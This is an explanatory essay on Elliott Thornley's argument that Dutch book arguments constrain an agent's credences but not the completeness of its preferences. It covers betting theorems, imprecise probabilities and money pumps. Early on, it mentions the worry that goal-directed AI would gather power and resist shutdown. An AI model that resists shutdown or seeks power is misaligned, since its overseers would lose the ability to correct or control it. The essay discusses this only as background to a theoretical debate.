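# Elliott Thornley on Dutch book arguments: why they support probabilism and not complete preferences

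## Thornley's claim and how a Dutch book works

In *There are no coherence theorems*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) argued that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey remarked in the 1920s that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are open to such a loss. Philosophers have since developed that remark into their best-known argument for probabilism, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Thornley's post does not dispute that argument, but challenges the larger conclusion, which writers on AI safety had drawn partly from Dutch book arguments, that sufficiently advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

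A utility is a number assigned to an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can all be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility, under a single assignment of utilities. The agent doesn't need to calculate expected utilities itself.

### The coherence argument

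The reasoning that Thornley answers usually goes by the name of the coherence argument. In his version it runs roughly like this:

1. Certain theorems establish that any agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximization is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit expected utility maximization.

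A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. For example, someone who pays a cent to flip a switch and another cent to flip it back could have had the same result and saved two cents by leaving the switch alone. The argument is persuasive largely because a very capable AI plausibly would not keep following such strategies.

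Authors who reach this conclusion typically add that such agents will be goal-directed. Katja Grace (2021) defends a version of this claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where "goal-directed" means "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Goal-directedness raises the worry that AI will gather power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down. The main reason to doubt that coherent agents will be goal-directed, given in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is that any history of behavior maximizes some utility function, since one can always write down a function that rates exactly that history above all others. So an agent could be perfectly coherent without being goal-directed in any interesting sense. Thornley objects to an earlier step, so if he is right, the argument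 fails whatever expected utility maximizers are like.

Dutch book arguments are among the results people cite when they say coherence theorems exist. Thornley's appendix quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that appeal to such theorems, and two of them mention Dutch books by name. One is *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas from mathematics and AI alignment. The page includes "Dutch book arguments" in a short list of coherence theorems and explains that if the odds at which you take bets do not match standard probabilities, you will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose or turn down combinations that are certain to win. This explanation is accurate. But the page also presents the whole family of theorems as a reason to expect that a very advanced AI will look as though it has a consistent utility function as well as probabilistic beliefs,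 and the Dutch book entry supports only the part about beliefs.

The other example is Rohin Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah reports that people often justify the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of conditions on preferences, by saying that "if you don't follow them, you can be Dutch-booked". He describes an argument that goes from not being Dutch-booked to the axioms, and then from the axioms to AI risk. He disputes the second step but not the first, which is the one that concerns Thornley.

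Shah explains "Dutch-booked" as a series of situations in which the agent is sure to lose utility relative to what it could have done. That fits a money pump better than a Dutch book. A money pump is a sequence of choices that leaves an agent with something it likes less than an option it could have had, and it need not involve any bets. Many writers use one name for both, and Thornley notes that in this literature "Dutch-booked", "money-pumped" and "exploited" all mean roughly the same. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Alan Hájek calls money pumps "closely related" but treats them as separate arguments about properties of preferences. The difference is essential to Thornley's claim, since a Dutch book in the strict sense exploits an agent's credences and a money pump exploits its preferences. This report therefore keeps the two terms separate from here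 on.

### Credences, preferences and preferential gaps

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. A preference is a comparison between options. Two farmers can both have credence 0.6 in rain while one prefers rain and the other prefers a dry day.

Decision theorists usually define preferences using a single relation between lotteries, "at least as preferred as". A lottery is any option that yields outcomes with particular probabilities, including an option with one certain outcome. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two lotteries, the agent either strictly prefers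 one to the other or is indifferent between them.

Thornley thinks an agent can fail to have complete preferences, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Completeness can seem automatic because an agent offered X and Y has to do something. On that view, the agent prefers X if it reliably takes X, prefers Y if it reliably takes Y, and is indifferent if it sometimes takes each. But Thornley argues that an arbitrary pick does not reveal whether the agent is indifferent or lacks a preference.

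Thornley tests for indifference by making one of the options slightly better or worse. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If one pot gains an eleventh bill, the agent will prefer that pot, and if it loses a bill instead, the agent will prefer the other. An agent is indifferent when any small change like this to either option gives it a preference.

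Now suppose the agent is choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and again has no preference. The agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If so, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is made slightly better or worse. In terms of the basic relation, neither the egg nor the album is at least as preferred as the other. Completeness rules out such gaps, so it is a real restriction, and anyone who thinks advanced AI will satisfy it needs to give a reason.

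Completeness is the first of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which carry the names of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The other three are:

- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a chance of some third lottery Z.
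- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility maximization if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Thornley uses the "only if" direction. An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness, so it is not an expected utility maximizer.

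### The Dutch book theorem

An agent's betting price for a proposition is the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Dutch book arguments assume that betting prices match credences, so an agent with credence 0.6 in rain will buy or sell the rain ticket at 60 cents. This is already an assumption about the agent's preferences. The Dutch book theorem itself is a mathematical result about prices. In Hájek's formulation, if a set of betting prices violates the probability axioms, then there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.

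Under the three axioms, no proposition has a probability below 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

An exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how a Dutch book works. An agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. A bookie sells the agent two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Neither purchase looks bad to the agent, since each ticket costs what the agent thinks it is worth. But the agent has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

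| | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The bookie can guarantee this without forecasting the weather, using only the agent's prices. An agent whose credences were too low would also lose. With credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, it would sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents, pay out $1, and lose 20 cents.

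Hájek shows how bookies can exploit every other violation in a similar way. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then have to pay out on it as well. An agent that prices a tautology at less than $1 will sell a ticket for less than the dollar it is certain to pay out, and one that prices it above $1 will buy a ticket for more than the dollar it will get back. Exploiting a violation of the rule about sums takes three bets. In Schwarz's example, an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and only 0.5 in "A or B", although A and B cannot both be true. It will buy the tickets on A and on B for 60 pence together and sell the ticket on "A or B" for 50. It then loses ten pence whatever happens, because if A or B comes true it collects a pound and pays a pound out, and if neither does, none of the tickets pays.

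### The converse theorem

This alone gives nobody a reason to obey the probability axioms, because those who obey them might be open to sure losses too. As Hájek jokes, everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to keep the rule if those who keep it die as well. A converse theorem rules this out by showing that no Dutch book exists at betting prices that obey the axioms. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), proved it independently. Lehman's paper is also an early printed source for the phrase "dutch book", which he attributes to bookmakers.

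The rain example shows why the converse holds. If the agent's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, buying the rain ticket at 60 cents gains it 40 cents with probability 0.6 and loses it 60 cents with probability 0.4. The expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. Buying the no-rain ticket at 40 cents also has an expected value of zero, since 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0. Selling a ticket instead of buying it reverses the signs, and larger stakes multiply each term by the same factor, so every bet at these prices has an expected value of zero.

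The expected value of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected values, so any finite set of these bets also has expected value zero. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no finite set of these bets can do that. One can also check this directly. If the agent buys *a* rain tickets and *b* no-rain tickets, with negative numbers standing for sales, it gains 40 × (*a* − *b*) cents when it rains and loses 60 × (*a* − *b*) cents when it does not. The agent therefore breaks even in both cases if *a* = *b*, and otherwise gains in one and loses in the other.

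The word "finite" matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that Kemeny and Lehman limit the bets they allow, and that people who satisfy the basic axioms can still be open to a Dutch book if they break some further norm. One such book requires infinitely many bets, and others involve bets made at different times.

The best-known result about bets at different times is due to David Lewis and concerns conditionalization, the rule that sets an agent's new credence in A, after learning E, to its old credence in "A and E" divided by its old credence in E. An agent that plans to respond to new evidence by any other rule will accept bets before and after the evidence arrives that add up to a sure loss. Brian Skyrms supplied the converse. These results again constrain credences, in this case how they change.

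### From credences to expected utility

Thornley combines the theorem and its converse into the claim that someone can induce an agent to accept a set of bets with a guaranteed net loss if and only if the agent's credences violate the probability axioms. He grants that this result, unlike most of the others on his list, concerns dominated strategies. But it implies only that an agent's credences must meet certain conditions. He writes that Dutch book arguments place "no constraints whatsoever on an agent's preferences".

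Expected utility maximization requires Completeness, which is a condition on preferences, so an argument whose conclusion is only about credences cannot establish Completeness. If the coherence argument is right that no advanced AI will leave itself open to a Dutch book, we may conclude that such a system's credences will be probabilities. This still leaves open whether the system can rank every pair of options.

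Dutch books are probably on the list because expected utility requires both probabilities and utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. A Dutch book argument can reasonably be used to supply the probabilities, but the utilities still have to come from somewhere else. On Thornley's account, none of the other theorems people cite can provide them in the way the coherence argument needs.

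The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from the four axioms and contains nothing about dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also derive expected utility from axioms without reference to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief and involves neither preferences nor dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Arbital's entry for it lists "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" among the things given.

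An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain illustrates the gap in the inference. It likes money and values each extra dollar as much as the last, so it prices the rain ticket at 60 cents and the other at 40 cents. By the converse theorem, no bookie can assemble a finite set of bets at those prices that is sure to cost it money. The same agent has a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar.

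No utility function fits this agent. A utility function assigns the same number to two options when the agent has no preference between them, so the album would have the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the agent prefers it with the dollar. This agent has impeccable credences and is safe from Dutch books, yet is not an expected utility maximizer. This counterexample shows that the conclusion does not follow.

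The example does not quite fit the word "whatsoever", because the agent's preferences have gaps about eggs and albums but none about money. It ranks every bet on the rain, to the cent, and without that ranking it could not have named the prices to which the theorem applies.

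## What the Dutch book theorem assumes about preferences

Whether Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's preferences depends on how closely credences are linked to preferences, and the argument's two main founders linked them very closely.

### Ramsey and de Finetti

Ramsey thought that people whose credences break the laws of probability already have faulty preferences. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls such credences inconsistent because they violate "the laws of preference between options", and adds that the person's choices would depend on the exact form in which someone offered the options. The sure loss is a symptom of this inconsistency. The agent that bought the rain and no-rain tickets one at a time, for $1.20 in total, was in effect buying a dollar, so it valued the same thing at $1.20 under one description and at $1 under another.

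Ramsey could argue this way because he assumed that, at least under idealized conditions, preferences reflect credences. On his view, the argument restricts preferences among bets, so Thornley's claim of "no constraints whatsoever" is false.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti is commonly read as identifying credences with betting prices. On that reading, a rule about credences is a rule about which exchanges the agent will make. Joseph Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, thinks this takes de Finetti too literally. De Finetti did ask for an "operational definition" of probability, but he explained that he meant a criterion for measuring it, and he described bets as a way of testing opinions that nobody can observe directly. He also worried that people facing a bookie would have reasons to hide their real probabilities, which they could not do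 if the bets defined those probabilities. Berkovitz's reading makes the link between credences and preferences weaker, but anyone who bets according to their credences still has to keep their preferences among bets in line with the probability axioms.

### Can belief stand alone?

Thornley's sentence would be easier to defend if credences had no essential connection to preferences. David Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, argues roughly that they have none. Credences explain much besides choices: a friend is sad because she has little confidence of getting a job, and a film character grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. Patients who are confident that their medicine works tend to improve, which has nothing to do with their preferences among bets. Christensen even finds it coherent to imagine a being that represents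 the world in degrees but has no preferences, and so has credences but no betting prices.

Christensen therefore rebuilds the Dutch book argument on a looser connection between credences and preferences. He says a credence "sanctions as fair" certain odds if it justifies the agent in being indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. He considers a "simple agent", which values only money and values every dollar equally. If its credences break the probability axioms, they sanction odds at which a set of bets is certain to cost it money. Those odds are defective, and Christensen concludes that the beliefs behind them are defective too. He uses the simple agent's preferences only to diagnose the problem, so he thinks the same beliefs would be just as faulty in an agent with richer values, or with none.

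If this works, the argument's conclusion is about credences alone. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch book arguments, replies that the argument still depends on preferences, only less visibly. Beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so Christensen has found fault with the combination of the simple agent's beliefs and preferences. For all Christensen has shown, the same beliefs might be harmless alongside other preferences. They might even benefit a simple agent if the bookies around it always left it on the winning side. Christensen answers that nothing suggests the defect comes from the simple agent's unusual values. He offers this as an intuition and gives no further argument to readers who don't share it.

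On de Finetti's view, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain is indifferent between buying and selling the rain ticket at 60 cents, and on Christensen's view, a simple agent with that credence ought to be. Neither view allows for an agent with a preferential gap between buying and selling, which matters more for Completeness than their disagreement does.

### Halpern's four conditions

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern writes in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that the Dutch book theorem assumes the agent is able and willing to post fair odds, at which it is indifferent between betting for and against a proposition. He points out that stock traders don't do this, because the price at which they will buy is usually lower than the price at which they will sell.

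Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the assumption explicit by setting out four conditions that he takes from Halpern. They concern an agent's preferences among bets and sets of bets. Every bet here has an opposite. The opposite of buying the rain ticket at 60 cents is buying the no-rain ticket at 40 cents, which gives exactly the same gains and losses as selling the rain ticket at 60. The conditions are:

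- **Dominance:** if one set of bets pays at least as much as another however the world turns out, the agent finds it at least as good.
- **Transitivity:** the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of that name, applied to sets of bets.
- **Complementarity:** for any proposition and any price, the agent finds the bet at least as good as its opposite, or the opposite at least as good as the bet.
- **Package:** if each bet in one list is at least as good as its counterpart in another list, the whole of the first list is at least as good as the whole of the second.

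According to this form of the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, then the agent's betting prices obey the probability axioms.

Complementarity, a part of Completeness, requires the agent to rank every bet against its opposite, and so rules out a preferential gap between them. As Bradley notes, it is weaker than full Completeness because it does not require the agent to compare other pairs of bets. An agent could satisfy it and still be unable to rank a bet on rain against a bet on an election.

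Thornley's proof needs Complementarity to show that an agent's buying and selling prices are equal. The buying price is the highest price at which the agent finds buying a ticket at least as good as selling it, and the selling price is the lowest price at which it finds selling at least as good as buying. Dominance and Package prevent the buying price from being higher than the selling price, since an agent that bought at 60 cents and sold at 40 would lose 20 cents for certain. But they allow it to be lower. Suppose the buying price is 40 cents and the selling price is 60. At 50 cents, the agent finds neither buying nor selling at least as good as the other, which Complementarity forbids. The same is true at every other price between 40 and 60 cents.

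The rule about sums then follows. If A and B cannot both be true, the other three conditions ensure that the buying price of "A or B" is at least the sum of the buying prices of A and B, and that its selling price is at most the sum of their selling prices. When every proposition's buying price equals its selling price, the price of "A or B" must equal the sum of the prices of A and B.

### Why an agent might reject Complementarity

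Bradley thinks Complementarity is too strong when the agent has little evidence, and illustrates this with an urn based on an example by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 100 marbles. 30 are red, and the other 70 are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. There may be no yellow marbles, so a very cautious agent might refuse to pay anything for a ticket on yellow, and likewise for blue.

Under Complementarity, this caution leads to a sure loss. An agent that won't buy the yellow ticket at 10 pence must be willing to take the opposite bet and pay 90 pence for a ticket on "not yellow". It must also be willing to pay 90 pence for "not blue". It is also willing to pay 60 pence for "not red", because 70 of the marbles are not red. The three tickets cost £2.40. Whichever marble comes out, exactly two of them pay £1 each, so the agent loses 40 pence.

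So there is a Dutch book against this agent, but only if refusing a bet obliges it to accept the opposite one. Bradley points out that an agent might refuse to bet on yellow because it has good evidence that yellow is unlikely, in which case it should be glad to bet against yellow. But it might also refuse because it has hardly any evidence about yellow, and then it can reasonably decline both bets.

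One could respond by forcing the agent to pick a side of every bet. Bradley agrees that the agent would then have to obey the probability axioms or suffer a sure loss. But he compares this to forcing someone to quote only prices of 0 or 1. To avoid a Dutch book, the person would have to quote 1 for some propositions and 0 for the rest in a logically consistent way, but this would not show that they were certain of anything.

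Jon Williamson defends single prices on other grounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports. He argues that people may refuse all bets except at wildly favorable odds, and that we then learn little about what they believe, whereas we learn something from a single price. This is a fair reason to ask for single prices when measuring a belief, but it doesn't show that the agent had a single price before anyone asked. Mark Kaplan makes this point with the example of someone who is forced to name a number and says 0.8, but may have had no reason to choose that number.

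### An agent with two prices

The rain tickets show what happens without Complementarity. Suppose an agent will buy a $1 ticket on rain for up to 40 cents and will sell one for no less than 60 cents. It has the same two prices for the ticket on no rain. These are its possible trades at the least favorable prices it accepts:

| Trade | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the rain ticket for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
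| Sells the no-rain ticket for $0.60 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Buys the no-rain ticket for $0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Sells the rain ticket for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |

A bookie who tries the trick from the earlier example loses 20 cents. If the agent buys both tickets, it spends 80 cents and collects a dollar. If it sells both, it takes in $1.20 and pays out a dollar.

Larger combinations of trades don't help the bookie. In every row of the table, the two entries add up to +20 cents. So however many trades the bookie arranges, the agent's total if it rains plus its total if it doesn't is positive, and the two totals can't both be losses. Prices that are better for the agent only increase these totals.

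This agent is safe from Dutch books without having any single credence in rain. If the probability of rain is *p*, buying the rain ticket at 40 cents has an expected value of 100*p* − 40 cents, which is non-negative when *p* is at least 0.4. Buying the no-rain ticket at 40 cents has an expected value of 60 − 100*p* cents, which is non-negative when *p* is at most 0.6. Every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore fits the agent's prices, and its betting doesn't favor any one of them.

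An agent with two prices can miss a sure gain. Suppose a bookie offers each ticket at 45 cents. The agent turns down each ticket on its own, even though buying both would guarantee a 10-cent profit. Bradley replies that an agent that keeps Dominance will accept the pair when the bookie offers both tickets together, because together they guarantee a gain. Such an agent has more trouble with Adam Elga's two bets, which arrive one after the other.

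### A gap or mere caution

An agent's refusal to trade at 50 cents does not prove that it has a preferential gap, because an agent with complete preferences might refuse too.

Two agents might both take seriously every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. The first prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in that range. The second follows a rule that Bradley lists as one possibility. It values each option at its lowest expected value in that range and picks the option with the highest value.

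Both agents quote the same prices. For the second agent, buying the rain ticket at 50 cents scores −10, because at a probability of 0.4 it expects to lose 10 cents. Selling at 50 cents also scores −10, because at a probability of 0.6 it expects the same loss. Not betting scores 0, so it declines both bets. It will buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 60 cents or more.

Thornley's sweetening test distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose each agent has to either buy or sell the rain ticket at 50 cents, and neither has a preference. If the purchase price then drops to 49 cents while the selling price stays the same, the second agent scores buying at −9 and selling at −10, so it prefers to buy. Since a single cent was enough to create a preference, it had been indifferent. The first agent still has no preference, so it has a real gap. At a probability of 0.45, for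 instance, buying at 49 cents has an expected value of −4 cents and selling at 50 has one of +5, while at 0.55 buying has the higher expected value.

The cautious agent ranks all the options because it gives each a single number, so it satisfies Complementarity. It escapes the theorem by violating Package. The agent considers one rain ticket and one no-rain ticket, each at 50 cents, equally good. Package then requires two rain tickets to be at least as good as one of each. But the agent scores two rain tickets at −20 and one of each at 0, since one of each is certain to break even.

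This agent also does not maximize expected winnings under any single probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the expected values of the two sides of a bet are equal in size and opposite in sign, so an agent with a single probability always finds at least one side acceptable. The cautious agent would rather take neither side. Agents can therefore avoid sure loss while falling short of expected utility maximization in different ways, and only some of these agents have preferential gaps.

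### What avoiding sure loss delivers

The two-price agent is one case of a general result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, de Finetti's argument assumed that someone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and P. M. Williams, in 1975, and Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, developed theories that do without it.

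Their starting point is the gamble, which assigns a gain or loss to each way the world could turn out, in units that the agent values equally. An agent's desirable gambles are those it would accept. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, give four conditions for a set of desirable gambles to be coherent:

- It includes every gamble that might gain something and cannot lose.
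- It excludes the gamble that pays zero whatever happens.
- If it includes a gamble, it includes the same gamble at any larger or smaller stakes.
- If it includes two gambles, it includes their sum.

These conditions rule out sure losses. Suppose a coherent set included a gamble that lost in every case. The reverse of that gamble would gain in every case, so the set would include it too. The two gambles add up to zero, so the set would also have to include the zero gamble, which the conditions exclude.

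An agent's buying price for a gamble is the most it would pay for the gamble, and its selling price is the least it would accept to take the other side. If the gambles it finds desirable are coherent, there is a set of probabilities for which each gamble's buying price is its lowest expected value across the set and its selling price is its highest. For the two-price agent, the set contains the probabilities of rain from 0.4 to 0.6.

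None of the four conditions requires the agent to accept either a gamble or its reverse. If the agent does accept one or the other for every gamble except the zero gamble, its set of desirable gambles is what Zaffalon and Miranda call maximal, or complete. Its buying and selling prices then coincide, which leaves a single probability. De Finetti's theory is this special case. Conversely, a single probability requires a complete set, except possibly for gambles on which the agent expects to break even exactly.

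Zaffalon and Miranda also connect the theory to incomplete preferences, which decision theorists had studied separately. They extend gambles to cover several kinds of prize and assume that the agent has a worst option. They then prove that coherent sets of desirable gambles are equivalent to coherent incomplete preferences. An agent can therefore have preferential gaps among its bets and still meet every requirement for avoiding sure loss.

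Thornley's "if and only if" statement of the Dutch book argument needs a qualification for the same reason. It holds for agents that have one credence in each proposition and will bet on either side at the matching price. The two-price agent has no such credences, and no bookie can make a book against it. Anyone who argues that advanced AI will have precise probabilities because it will avoid sure losses must also claim that it will rank every bet against its opposite.

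"No constraints whatsoever" is too strong, because an agent that bets by its credences must have coherent preferences among bets to avoid Dutch books. But this doesn't help anyone derive Completeness. The usual argument assumes part of Completeness, and needs that part even to reach precise credences. That assumption covers only bets and their opposites, so an agent can satisfy it without ranking the egg and the album. To show that this gap is a mistake, one would need to show that the gap itself causes a loss.

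## The money pump against incomplete preferences and Thornley's answer

Money pumps exploit preferences directly, so a defender of Completeness can use one to try to show that a preferential gap leads to a loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses them to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as requirements of rationality. In his pumps, the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, and it must have known all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose to an exploiter who knows more than they do.

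### How a pump forces a loss

The book opens with an example from 1955. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The candidate starts with the contract for the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post. The candidate then pays $20 to swap that for the associate post and another $20 to return to the full professorship, losing $60 in total.

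A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid this version of the pump by using backward induction, which means working out what they would do at the last offer, using that to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start. At the last offer, they would certainly pay to swap the associate post for the full one, so accepting the associate post means ending up with the full professorship and $60 less. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor, so they stop after the first swap.

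The dean can get around this by asking for money first, in what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If they refuse, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The candidate would choose the assistant post over the full one at the last offer, so they would take the associate post at the offer before it. Refusing to pay therefore means becoming an associate professor, and the candidate prefers to pay. Yet they could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. A pump like this is "forcing", because at every step the agent's preferences require the choice that leads to the loss.

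### The egg and the album

The pump that Thornley discusses comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang (1997) by way of Gustafsson. It uses three options: the Fabergé egg plus a dollar (A), the egg alone (A−) and the wedding album (B). The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It knows that it will face these choices:

- **Node 1:** take the egg and the dollar, or move on to node 2.
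- **Node 2:** take the album, or take the egg alone.

The agent doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it might move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone either, so it might then take the egg. That strategy is dominated, because the agent could have had the egg and a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between the album and the egg with the dollar would avoid this mistake, because it would prefer the album to the egg alone and so take the album at node 2.

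But this pump is non-forcing, because the agent could take the egg and the dollar at node 1, or the album at node 2, without acting against any preference, and it would lose nothing either way. Gustafsson agrees that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, since the exploiter may end up trading an album for an egg and a dollar. Still, an agent that picks arbitrarily whenever it has a gap will sometimes lose the dollar, and a very capable AI would presumably avoid even an occasional loss.

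### A policy for avoiding the pump

Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent that moves on at node 1 has turned down the egg and the dollar together. It strictly disprefers the egg alone to the egg and the dollar, so at node 2 it takes the album. It had no preference between the album and the egg, so the policy doesn't make it do anything it would rather not do.

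Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X at node 1 and can now choose Y or Z. If it had strictly preferred X to both, it would have foreseen this choice and taken X, so it does not strictly prefer X to both. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only by ruling out one option, say Y, when the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. But the policy rules out Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. The agent would then strictly prefer X to Z as well, which contradicts its having turned down X.

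The proof makes three assumptions:

- **The agent's strict preferences are transitive.** Otherwise it might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. The policy would then rule out Y and leave it with Z, which it likes less.
- **The agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered.**
- **The agent can use backward induction.**

The assumptions about knowledge and foresight are fair in an argument about preferences, because an agent that lacks knowledge or foresight can lose even if its preferences are complete. Suppose an agent turns down $10 because it expects a choice between $9 and $11, but the choice turns out to be between $9 and $8. It ends up with $9 when it could have had $10, because its beliefs were wrong. Even so, Thornley wrote in the comments that he had become less convinced that predictions about advanced AI can reasonably assume it will know the trades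 in advance.

The policy also needed a correction. A commenter described an agent that chooses one gamble over another, has it turn out badly, and is then offered a slightly worse version of the gamble it turned down. For instance, an agent might pass up a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100 for one with a 90% chance. Its ticket loses, and it can now buy the other ticket, still undrawn, for a dollar. It should obviously accept, since its own ticket is now worthless, but the policy forbids this because the other ticket minus a dollar is worse than the ticket it turned down.

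Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases in which "no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime". An agent may still end up with less than it could have had, but he thinks this is bad luck and no reason for the agent to revise its preferences. Taken literally, the new wording allows too much, because if a trader tossed a coin between node 1 and node 2, the policy would no longer stop the agent from taking the egg alone. The exception should presumably cover only news that affects how good the options are.

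### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson tries to turn the non-forcing pump into one that forces a loss, as the dean's second scheme does. He argues from a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. At node 2, the agent can no longer have both the egg and the dollar. Its earlier chance to have both is a sunk cost, so taking the egg alone is not irrational.

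Moving on and then taking the egg is still an irrational sequence, since the agent has given up a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, provided the agent's credences and preferences are not irrational. So if the choice at node 2 is not irrational, the choice to move on at node 1 must be. He also holds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so moving on is irrational even for an agent that would then take the album.

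He generalizes this into a rule of precaution. An agent should take an option if turning it down would leave the agent with a later choice between a slightly worse version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worse version. This rule protects the agent from Chang's pump, because the agent takes the egg and the dollar at node 1. But it also lets an exploiter predict what the agent will do, and Gustafsson designs the Precaution Money Pump to exploit this.

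Suppose the agent starts with the egg and two dollars, and that a dollar or two more or less wouldn't give it a preference between the egg and the album. An exploiter makes the agent up to four offers, stopping if the agent accepts one. If the agent refuses them all, it keeps the egg and the two dollars.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts | What Gustafsson's reasoning implies |
|---|---|---|
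| 1 | The egg and $1 | It accepts |
| 2 | The egg alone | It might accept or refuse |
| 3 | The album and $1 | It accepts |
| 4 | The album alone | It might accept or refuse |

The reasoning runs backward from offer 4, where the agent has a gap between the album and the egg with $2, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 therefore can't lead to anything it prefers to the album and $1, and might leave it with the album alone, which is worse. So it accepts offer 3. At offer 2, it is then in effect choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg and $1, and might leave it with the egg alone, which is worse. So the agent pays a dollar at the start, although it could have kept the egg and both dollars by refusing every offer. If its gaps also persist despite small differences in money,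 Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until the agent pays a large sum.

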